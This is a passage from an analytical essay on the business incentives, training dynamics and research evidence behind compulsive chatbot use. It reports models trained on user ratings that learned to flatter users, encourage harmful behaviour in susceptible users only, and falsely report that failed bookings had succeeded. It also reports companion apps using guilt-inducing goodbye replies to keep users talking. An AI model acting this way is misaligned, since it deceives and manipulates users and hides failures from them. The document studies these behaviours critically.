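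A flat fee therefore gives a company little reason to want more messages but a strong reason to make its product hard to give up. A coding tool that saves someone an hour a day is hard to give up, and so is an AI companion that its user feels guilty about leaving. The most profitable subscriber renews every month but rarely sends a message, like the gym member in DellaVigna and Malmendier's model.

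Heavy users can cost an AI company far more than they pay. TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for a subscriber who runs long coding and agent tasks up to the plan's limits. If costs rise in proportion to use, OpenAI loses money on anyone who uses more than about 1.4% of what the plan allows.

Companies have responded by discouraging use. According to Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026), the $200 plan now buys half the usage it once did. Turley compared an unlimited AI plan to an unlimited electricity plan, which nobody sells. Engadget's *Claude AI* reports, in explaining Anthropic's usage limits, that the company advises people to keep their prompts concise. Companies would have no reason to do any of this if they profited from every message.

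With a free plan, r becomes the chance that a user starts to pay. If an upgrade to an $8-a-month plan lasts ten months, it brings in $80 before costs. The company then recovers the cost of a hundred extra free messages if they raise the chance of an upgrade by about 0.6 percentage points. It gains most from people who want more messages than the free plan allows, so it has a reason to build the habit before charging for it.

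### Advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Annualized ad revenue was $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*, and $1 billion by August 31, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that it rose from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The $3 billion figure may reflect a holiday peak, and it is still less than a tenth of the roughly $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI projected for 2026.

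Rijo uses a price of $25 per thousand ad views, or 2.5 cents a view. At that price, a message that costs half a cent earns a profit of 2 cents if it carries an ad and loses half a cent if it doesn't, so the company breaks even when one message in five carries an ad. SQ Magazine reported that in March, ads reached fewer than 20% of eligible users on a given day. The average free message was therefore probably still losing money.

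OpenAI's total ad revenue gives a rough check. If people still sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, as they did in mid-2025, ad revenue of $1 billion a year would average about a tenth of a cent per message, and $3 billion about a third of a cent. People probably send more messages now, which would lower these averages. But the averages include messages from paying subscribers and from countries without ads, so ad revenue per message is higher for people who see ads. On these numbers, an extra message from a free user could bring in slightly more or slightly less than it costs to answer.

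But some messages are worth more to advertisers than others. In most ChatGPT campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or for results such as sales, not for views. Someone who asks three questions about dishwashers and clicks an ad worth $1 uses 1.5 cents of computing. Someone who talks about her day for 300 messages without clicking uses $1.50 of computing and brings in nothing. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* similarly describes ads as valuable when people are close to a decision.

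OpenAI also keeps ads away from conversations about mental health, and its *Ad policies* lists loneliness and grief as forms of "personal vulnerability". Some of the conversations most likely to become compulsive may therefore be among the least profitable. Social media feeds, by contrast, can show an ad after almost any post.

The difference could shrink in two ways. Computing costs are falling, and if a message cost a tenth of a cent, the company would break even by showing an ad on one message in twenty-five. Companies also gain when people bring them every question, including questions about what to buy, so they may want to build a daily habit even if most of the resulting conversations earn nothing.

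Meta can profit from a conversation that contains no ads. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) notes that Meta uses people's interactions with its AI features to personalize ads across its apps. A single remark about planning a wedding could help Meta target someone's Instagram ads for weeks. The hundredth message of an evening probably adds little to what the first few revealed, so Meta has more reason to get people to confide in its chatbot than to keep them talking. Long conversations might cost it money if people would otherwise have spent the time on Instagram or Facebook.

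### Charging by use and selling to employers

If a company charges for each message, the price replaces *a* in the formula. At 2 cents a message and a cost of half a cent, the company gains 1.5 cents each time, whatever the user's reason for writing. This rewards compulsive use more directly than a flat fee does. The charge may discourage some unplanned sessions, but 2 cents is too little to stop many people, especially if they bought credits weeks earlier.

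Charging by use is most common for software developers and businesses, who often run AI without anyone watching it. An agent can run up a large bill working on a company's code while its user sleeps. This gives the seller a reason to make the agent do unnecessary work, which wastes money but isn't compulsive use. OpenAI charges some public agencies by use. It has offered California's state and local agencies ChatGPT Enterprise with no monthly platform fee per user and half off the price of usage, as EconoTimes also reports.

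An employer that pays for its employees' AI use in effect acts as a commitment device, because the employer decides whether to renew while the employees face the temptation. Suppose an employer pays $30 a month for each employee, and a playful new feature leads one of them to send 100 messages unrelated to her job. The AI company spends 50 cents answering them. If the messages take up five hours of her time at $40 an hour, the employer loses $200 worth of work and has a good reason to cancel.

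This protection depends on employers noticing when use isn't productive. Hours of use are easier to count than work done, and a manager who has to justify the expense may simply report how many employees use the product every day. The AI company would then gain from raising that number, whether or not the use helps employees do their work.

### What companion apps charge for

Companion apps usually offer basic conversation for free and charge for extra features. Replika has sold subscriptions that unlock romantic relationships and voice calls. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, introduced a $9.99 monthly plan in 2023 that offered faster replies. Some apps also sell virtual currency that users can spend on gifts or pictures.

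According to the formula, these companies have the strongest reason to build attachment. They sell the relationship itself, so deepening it can make users more likely both to upgrade and to renew. Costs probably hold them back less, too, because friendly conversation doesn't need the most expensive models. If a reply costs a twentieth of a cent, 100 extra replies cost 5 cents, and on a $10 plan, raising the chance of a single renewal by half a percentage point would cover that.

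The market for companion apps is small so far. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated in August 2025 that 337 of them were earning money and had taken in $82 million in total in the first half of the year. The top tenth earned 89% of the revenue. These figures leave out ChatGPT and other general assistants, which many people also use for company. Low revenue doesn't weaken each app's incentive to encourage compulsive use. If few users ever pay, an app may depend on a small, devoted group for its income, as gambling sites do.

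### Would users be better off paying?

Ichihashi and Kim also solve a version of their model in which each service, like Netflix, charges a fixed price to join and earns nothing from attention. Every service then sets its addictiveness, d, to zero. An addictive feature would make the service less worth joining, so the company would have to lower its price, and it would earn nothing from the extra time people spent.

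Users can nevertheless be better off with free services. In the earlier example with 0.6 hours of attention, two free rivals set d at 0.070, and the user's payoff is 0.112. If both charge a price p instead, they set d at zero and raise p until she would do just as well by dropping one of them:

2 × [1 − e^(−0.3)] − 0.3 − 2p = 1 − e^(−0.6) − 0.3 − p

This gives p = 0.067 and a payoff of 0.084. The addictive features reduced what she got from the two services by 0.107, but the two prices cost her 0.134.

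This is because addictive features also make her alternative more valuable. If she drops one service, she can spend the freed 0.3 hours on the other. That time is worth 0.192 to her if the other service has no addictive features, and 0.206 if it is one of the free, addictive ones, because addictiveness raises the value of each additional minute. To keep her, each company has to leave her at least as much value as she would gain by moving that time to its rival, so she keeps more when the rival is addictive.

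Ichihashi and Kim prove that this always happens when there are at least two services and the user has a fixed amount of attention that she loses nothing by giving. In the example she does lose something by giving her time, but she spends all 0.6 hours either way, so the comparison is the same. Paying is also worse for her with a monopolist. At 0.6 hours, a free monopolist adds no addictive features and leaves her 0.151, while one that charges sets its price at 0.151 and leaves her nothing.

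Before prices, the two paid services are worth more to her than the free ones, but the companies take a larger share of that value. The result also depends on the user knowing how addictive the services are. If she thinks they are half as addictive as they are, she gets about −0.003 from the free rivals, as in the earlier example, but still 0.084 from the paid ones. In this example, then, a user who underestimates the addictiveness that much is better off paying.

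Actual subscriptions also differ from Ichihashi and Kim's model because the model's user pays once, before she has formed a habit, while a chatbot subscriber decides every month whether to keep paying. She may have formed a habit by the third month. A company that can't earn anything from her attention can still profit if she is reluctant to cancel, as in the renewal example. The prediction of zero addictiveness therefore fits a single payment better than a monthly plan that renews automatically.

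### When a company sells both ads and subscriptions

OpenAI combines subscriptions with advertising. A free user who dislikes ads can pay for a higher plan, or stay on the free plan without ads and accept fewer messages a day. Ji and colleagues model a monopolist that designs plans like these by choosing each plan's reply quality, amount of advertising and price. Their model doesn't include addiction or rival companies. In it, users differ in how much they value quality, and ads make a plan less useful to them. Better replies make the ads more valuable, since an assistant that understands a request can match it to a product.

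They find that advertising can bring useful service to people who would otherwise get none, while people on better plans lose. For example, suppose an ad-free plan is worth $30 to someone, and a middle plan that costs $8 is worth $20. She would gain $12 from the middle plan, so the company can charge her at most $18 for the ad-free one. If ads make the middle plan worth only $16 to her, her gain falls to $8, and the company can charge up to $22 for the same ad-free plan.

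A moderate limit on advertising can be best for users overall, because a complete ban would remove the money that pays for cheaper plans. Cheaper computing can improve the quality of replies and reduce the amount of advertising. If costs fall far enough, total ad revenue can still rise, because each remaining ad appears beside a better reply.

Although Ji and colleagues don't study habits, their model suggests a limit on how far a company will go to please free users, because every improvement to a free plan makes the paid ones harder to sell. A company with paid plans may therefore keep some of its most habit-forming features for people who already pay. ChatGPT's memory, for example, is more limited on the free plan, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT*. Advertising might also weaken these features. In a survey of 1,000 American users that Ji and colleagues cite, 27% said they would be less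 willing to use personalization if their assistant introduced ads.

### What companies say they optimize

Before the ads began, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and pledged to put users' trust ahead of revenue. Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust* reports that OpenAI ranks trust first, followed by value to users, value to advertisers, and revenue, but notes doubts about whether these principles will last.

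The promise about time is easy to believe at present, because the time people spend mostly costs OpenAI money. In August 2025 it began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. For the same reason, its record so far is weak evidence of what it would do if long sessions became profitable.

Return visits matter more to the company. When the interviewer asked Turley to divide 100 points among measures such as users, revenue and engagement, he said he would put them all on long-term retention, meaning whether people still come back after three months. He thinks retention shows that ChatGPT is solving people's problems, and that revenue follows from it. He also said no single measure is enough, and that search and personalization had done a lot to bring people back.

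A flat subscription also rewards retention, which rises with habit as well as with usefulness. The interviewer described outside data that favour usefulness, in which many people who had stopped using ChatGPT returned months later. In Becker and Murphy's model, a habit fades during a long break, so a new need or a better product explains these returns more easily than habit does. We can infer less from the data about people who never stopped.

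### Do the conditions in the models hold?

The predictions of the models in earlier sections depend on a few features of the market, which the table compares across three types of AI product. The comparisons of growth, entry and memory rest on reported facts, and the others are mostly inferences.

| Condition | General assistants | Companion chatbots | AI-driven feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use several at once (multi-homing) | Easy, because many have free plans | Easy at first, harder after attachment to one | Common |
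| Attention is scarce | Probably not yet, as the number of users is still growing | Likely for the heaviest users | Likely for many users |
| New companies can enter freely | Cheaply with slightly older models, but not at the frontier | Yes | No, because a feed needs content and an audience |
| Habit is specific to one brand | Partly, through memory | Strongly, through memory and personality | Partly, through viewing history |
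| Users foresee their habit | Poorly at first | Probably poorly | Partly |
| Extra use is profitable | Rarely on a flat fee, sometimes with ads | Mainly if it raises upgrades or renewals | Yes |

The last row matters most for Ichihashi and Kim's prediction about business stealing. A company has no reason to take minutes of use from a rival if it loses money on them. Someone who runs out of free messages on one assistant and moves to another is multi-homing, but the first company may be better off when she leaves for the day. If advertising makes each message clearly profitable, both companies will have a reason to compete for her time when she switches like this.

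Attention doesn't yet seem scarce for assistants. ChatGPT grew from about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 to more than a billion by August 2026, so it can still add use without taking it from other chatbots. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a monopolist has the most to gain from addictive features when attention isn't scarce, and a rival can then help users. User growth is imperfect evidence that attention is plentiful, though, because some users may already have no time for longer conversations.

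Companies can enter the market cheaply with models just behind the frontier. Novaknown cites an estimate that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Developing the leading models is far more expensive, and OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But a companion app doesn't need its own model. Of the 337 companion apps that Appfigures counted, 128 had appeared in 2025. New apps can increase competition for attention, but each gains little time from a user who is already attached to another app.

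Users can form such attachments to a particular version of a chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested the loss of something they were fond of, and the company brought the old model back for paying subscribers. For these users, better models from rivals were no substitute. Companies that compete for new users have more to gain when attachments are this specific, as in the cigarette market, where smokers form habits for particular brands.

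Foresight is the hardest condition to judge. Turley said that many people take months to discover what ChatGPT can do for them, so new users can't predict how much they will use it. Triviza's model suggests that this mistake needn't harm new users if they mainly underestimate how much they will enjoy the product. But a new user of a companion app may underestimate how unpleasant it will be to go without it, and she can then end up worse off for signing up.

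## Can training and testing make a chatbot compulsive without anyone intending it?

A company can build a chatbot that is hard to stop using without intending to, just by repeatedly choosing the versions that people rate highly or come back to.

Companies make these choices at two stages. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Later, the company may run an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the measures the company compares, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

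Suppose a company tests two versions of an assistant that differ in dozens of small ways. For example, the second version more often ends a reply by offering to reveal something else. The company gives each version to a million people. The next week, 60% of the first group come back, compared with 61% of the second. In groups this large, chance can't plausibly explain a one-point difference, so the company releases the second version without knowing what brought people back. If it adopts twenty changes in a year and each raises time spent by 1%, time spent rises by 22% over the year.

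Ratings can favour flattery in the same way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which some kinds of sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) increased after training on people's preferences, possibly because people prefer replies that agree with them. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that affirming replies tend to score well in short-term evaluations.

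Selecting for long conversations could favour emotional appeals. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot wrote it. People who want a romance may talk longer anyway, so this doesn't show that romance prolonged the conversations. But a company that trained on old logs and rewarded replies followed by long conversations would favour romantic replies even if they had no effect on length, whereas an A/B test would favour them only if they prolonged conversations.

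In Ichihashi and Kim's model, each company chooses how addictive its service is and knows what it has chosen, roughly like a slot-machine designer who makes a loss sound like a win. Applying the model to chatbots is an inference, but training and testing change the company's position in two ways. First, the company spends little extra to find addictive features, because they turn up in tests it was running anyway. Second, it may not know it has added them, because a short test may detect that people stay longer but not that the service has become less worth joining. For example, if a feature raises use by 5% within two weeks but drives away 3% of subscribers over the next six months, a two-week test will make it look like a success.

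### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

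An invented example shows how a modest change in the signals can have a large effect. Say an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 on both. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the honest reply's total is

0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w = 0.8 − 0.3w

The flattering reply always totals 0.7. Training favours honesty as long as w is below one third, and flattery once it is above.

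OpenAI's pre-release checks for the update did not include a test for sycophancy. The other automated tests looked good, and the people who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results from users. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about a day.

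In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over bad behaviour even if A/B tests looked good.

Reporting by The New York Times makes the episode look less accidental. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company adjusted its product and "inadvertently" destabilized some users' minds. But according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that the model was "too eager to keep the conversation going". The company overruled the team when A/B tests showed that people kept coming back. The Decoder, also summarizing the Times, reports that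 daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success under Nick Turley.

In both accounts, good results from users outweighed the doubts of staff. The flattery may have begun as a side effect, but some people at OpenAI noticed a problem before the release. A company can therefore keep a trait nobody asked for because removing it would mean giving up a good test result.

### Training a model on user feedback

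The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it can't show what user ratings would do by themselves. A few months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied the effect of ratings in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other AI models to play the users and rate its replies. They trained the model to write more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the low-rated ones, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

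They tried four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or theft, and the trained model encouraged them.
- When users asked for advice about trying something harmful for the first time, it left out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, it agreed strongly with users' views, however extreme.
- When a ticket-booking tool failed, users gave low ratings if the model told them about the error. After training, it often told them the booking had succeeded.

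These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had rarely shown most of them.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify the gameable users because background information described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the researchers removed this explicit description but left other differences between the groups.

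Harm to so few people is hard to find. If 2% of conversations are harmful, someone who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones (0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's.

In Bhargava's model, addictive design drives away users who dislike it. A chatbot that used such design only on susceptible users could keep them without annoying the rest. This is an inference, because the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' study could not leave for a rival.

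Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Williams and colleagues also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model began talking people out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination, a tactic that would be harder for a company to catch.

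The simulated users are the main weakness of these experiments. Williams and colleagues concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic, and they chose the 2% share of gameable users rather than estimating it from real people. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about lower-stakes factual and coding questions. The experiments by Williams and colleagues also rewarded approval in conversations of one or two turns. When they trained on up to ten turns, the process was unstable and did not cause significantly more harm. So the results are better evidence about training on ratings than about training for long sessions.

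The harm also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Those models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Benchmarks can show whether a newer, finished chatbot has these traits, but not whether user feedback caused them.

### When a user says goodbye

Companion apps have a particularly good opportunity to prolong use because people often announce that they are leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

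The researchers then tested how six popular apps responded to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, an AI model playing the user exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced none.

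Flourish shows that a companion doesn't have to behave this way, but the audit can't establish how the other apps came to do so. A company might have written such replies into its chatbot's instructions, or training might have produced them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose from popular characters the apps displayed, and users create many of the characters on such apps. If clingy characters keep people chatting longer and apps promote whatever is popular, clinginess could spread without anyone at the company asking for it.

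How the apps earn money doesn't explain the differences well either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, but Chai had the lowest rate of the five.

Some appeals to stay are clearly deliberate. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* reports that Character.ai told people who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love we shared". An account-deletion page shows everyone the same text, so somebody presumably wrote or approved it.

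De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of these replies by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and could leave or keep chatting. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
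|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begging the user not to leave | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they enjoyed it. The hint made people curious, and several of the other replies angered them, so they wrote back to object. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that in about three quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many people were also polite, and some reassured the chatbot as they left.

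The begging reply closely fits Ichihashi and Kim's definition of addictiveness because it holds people a little longer while making the app less worth keeping. After the first experiment, participants on Reddit called the chatbot clingy and compared it to former partners. A company would keep this reply if it measured only what users did in the rest of the session, but might well drop it if it tracked cancellations.

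The hint is more troubling because it kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit than the neutral reply did, even though they rated it as more manipulative. Companies may therefore drop clumsy tactics that irritate customers and keep subtler ones. In Ichihashi and Kim's terms, people may underestimate how addictive the hint is, which would give rivals a reason to use it more.

These experiments have limits. An extra 82 seconds is a small loss if it happens once, and people might learn to ignore the hint after hearing it every night. The quitting scores come from people imagining a fictional app, and someone attached to a companion may put up with behaviour that a stranger finds creepy. Recognizing a tactic also may not be enough to resist it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes focus groups in which people who noticed a chatbot's flattery still felt drawn in by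 it.

### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers now test for these traits with several benchmarks, which are standard tests run on many models. An early one, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), used 660 prompts written to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour. One kind, "user retention", meant fostering a false sense of friendship. It appeared in 77% of the relevant conversations across 14 models, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. The prompts were written to provoke this behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use were presumably much lower.

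Another benchmark, HumaneBench, also tested whether models continue to behave well when instructed not to. According to ForkLog, 10 of 15 models became harmful when the researchers told them to ignore humane principles. Even without that instruction, models encouraged people to keep chatting after hours of conversation, though Built In reports that most otherwise behaved safely.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results. It tests 26 models, including several from September 2026, on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT, some of them rewritten. It checks the replies for nine behaviours, including flattery, claims to have feelings, and "engagement hooks", which prolong a conversation or encourage return visits beyond what the user asked for.

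Some companies have improved quickly. xAI's Grok-3 failed 67.3% of the checks, the most of any model. Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%, the fewest, and Grok-4.7 also had the lowest rate for engagement hooks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed 27.2% in April 2026, and its GPT-6-Astra failed 19.2% in September. Anthropic's Claude Opus models barely changed, failing 30.8% in February and 28.6% in September, and the models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed around 60%.

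Huang and colleagues had published most of the test in May, so companies could have trained their models to pass it. But Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra also had the lowest failure rates, 20.1% and 24.0%, on longer conversations that the researchers kept private, which suggests that the improvement is real.

The measure of engagement hooks is less reliable than the overall score. When Huang and colleagues reworded a few prompts without changing their meaning, the verdict on hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons. Hooks are hard to define because a question at the end of a reply may be a useful offer or a way to keep someone talking.

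MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports bleaker preliminary results for ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. In emotional conversations, the models invited the user to continue all but 1.7% of the time.

The two benchmarks are more compatible than they look. ImpactBench judges whole conversations, so a single hook may be enough to fail. If a model added a hook to one reply in three, independently each time, only 1.7% of its ten-reply conversations would have none, since (2/3)¹⁰ = 0.017. ImpactBench's simulated users also put pressure on the models, and MIT Media Lab cautions that its scores don't estimate how common a behaviour is in ordinary use.

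### Do companies correct for it?

The argument that chatbots won't become compulsive by accident is that companies have good reasons to prevent it. Flattery makes an assistant less useful, clinginess annoys people, and a company can train against both once it measures them. The results for Grok and GPT models show that companies can reduce these traits within months.

In *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, the blogger varunprajan quotes the Times as reporting in November 2025 that OpenAI had since made ChatGPT safer, which had reduced usage. This drop would be expected if the traits OpenAI removed had driven some of the earlier use. OpenAI didn't necessarily make the changes for fear of losing customers, though, because it was also facing lawsuits, including one alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to a teenager's suicide.

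OpenAI continues to look for harm that ratings might miss. In *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, Faisal (2026), again drawing on the Times, reports that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations are requests for life advice, according to an internal document. In that document, OpenAI's researchers warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions, so the company had not eliminated the harm by then.

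The evidence is weaker for companion apps. Huang and colleagues tested general-purpose models without the instructions that companies add when they build a product. An app maker can tell a well-behaved model to act like a jealous partner. Flourish avoided manipulative goodbyes, but that doesn't show that its larger competitors are moving in the same direction.

Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would help with only some traits. A six-month test could show that begging people to stay drives them away. But it might not catch the hint that provokes curiosity, and it could favor a feature that makes people reluctant to leave.

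A company could try to measure the habit itself. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, did this with records from short-video apps, using an equation that resembles Becker and Murphy's model:

preference for a clip = aC − ½bC² + wCT

C is based on how long a person watches the clip, and T is a total of what she has already watched in that session, with older viewing counting for less. The first two terms describe ordinary enjoyment that levels off. The last term describes reinforcement, with strength w. Xu and colleagues found that w was positive in both of their short-video datasets. In a simulation that used AI models as viewers, showing more varied videos reduced the addictive pattern.

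The study's estimate isn't yet a good measure of compulsion. The preference score partly depends on how much of the clip a person watched, so watch time appears on both sides of the equation. The estimate also covers only a single session, while a habit carries over from day to day. A run of good videos could produce the same pattern. Still, the study shows that companies already hold much of the data they would need to look for reinforcement in individual users. They could use a better estimate to protect the users most at risk or to find those who are easiest to keep watching.

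## How much use of apps and chatbots is compulsive?

Viewing records show only how long people watched, so finding out how long they would have chosen to watch takes an experiment. Allcott and colleagues ran one on social media in 2020. Researchers have since run several trials with chatbots, but none measures compulsive use the way that experiment did.

### Paying people to use their phones less

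Allcott and colleagues recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media. Participants installed an app that recorded what was on their screen every five seconds. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which people used for an average of 153 minutes a day at the start. The results come from the 1,933 people who stayed to the end.

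A random quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks, up to $150. They reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the other participants, and in the following three weeks 12 minutes less. They no longer had a financial reason to use the apps less, so the lasting reduction is good evidence of a habit.

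People learned about the payments three weeks in advance, which allowed a test of foresight like the one with announced cigarette taxes. Someone who took her habit into account would cut down early to want the apps less once the payments began. Allcott and colleagues calculate that fully forward-looking people would have cut their use by 16 minutes a day during the wait. The actual reduction was about 5 minutes, and only 2 in the second half of the wait, when foresight should have had the most effect. Yet in surveys the same people correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended, so they understood the habit but mostly ignored it when deciding what to do.

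To measure self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues let a randomly chosen 60% of participants set daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day. Some people could override a limit at once, some had to wait up to 20 minutes, and others couldn't override it. Nobody was paid to set limits, but 89% set at least one that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

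Low use of existing commitment devices, such as apps that limit phone use, is poor evidence that few people want help. Before the experiment, only 5% of participants used such an app, and 23% said they were moderately or very interested in limits. Almost nine in ten set limits when a survey guided them through it. The survey's encouragement probably raised that number, but most people kept their limits for weeks after the last survey.

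### How 16% becomes 31%

The limits cut use by 16%, but Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of it. The difference comes from habit. Each unplanned minute makes a person want more later, so removing the unplanned minutes for good should reduce use further than a few weeks of limits can. In their model, the consumption stock changes every three weeks:

next stock = ρ × (stock + use)

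Here ρ is the share that carries over. The payments lowered use by 56, 19 and 12 minutes in successive three-week periods, which gives

ρ = 12/19 − 19/56 ≈ 0.3

The same figures imply that each minute of stock adds about 1.15 minutes to daily use. If a person's use is steady, her stock is about 0.43 (0.3/0.7) times her daily use. Habit therefore accounts for about 49% of her use (1.15 × 0.43).

In their first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. Allcott and colleagues treat this as the direct effect of temptation. The total excess, E, also includes the habit that the excess itself creates:

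E = 24.3 + 0.49 × E

This gives about 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of 153.

The 31% is partly an extrapolation, and one result fits it badly. If the limits were weakening people's habits, their effect should have grown over the twelve weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. However, the estimate also assumes that the limits removed all temptation, which is unlikely because some people could override them immediately. Most of the other assumptions Allcott and colleagues tried gave higher figures. For these participants, 16% is a reasonable low estimate and 31% a reasonable central one.

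Total phone use fell by less than either figure suggests. About 12 of the 22 minutes that the limits freed went to other apps on the same phone.

Participants were partly aware of the problem. They underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use. Allcott and colleagues infer that participants foresaw about three quarters of the temptation they would feel.

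### How the problem varies, and what it costs

The effect varies widely around the average. In their June 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The first figure was 26% in the 2022 version of their paper. Allcott and colleagues inferred these figures from how strict people's limits were, so someone who set no limits because she didn't recognize her problem would appear not to have one.

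Using the apps less helped people modestly. The payments improved an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, which is roughly 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help or group training. The limits improved it by 0.04, too little to distinguish from zero. People mainly reported better concentration and less distraction. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not clearly change, though neither the payments nor the limits had much time to work.

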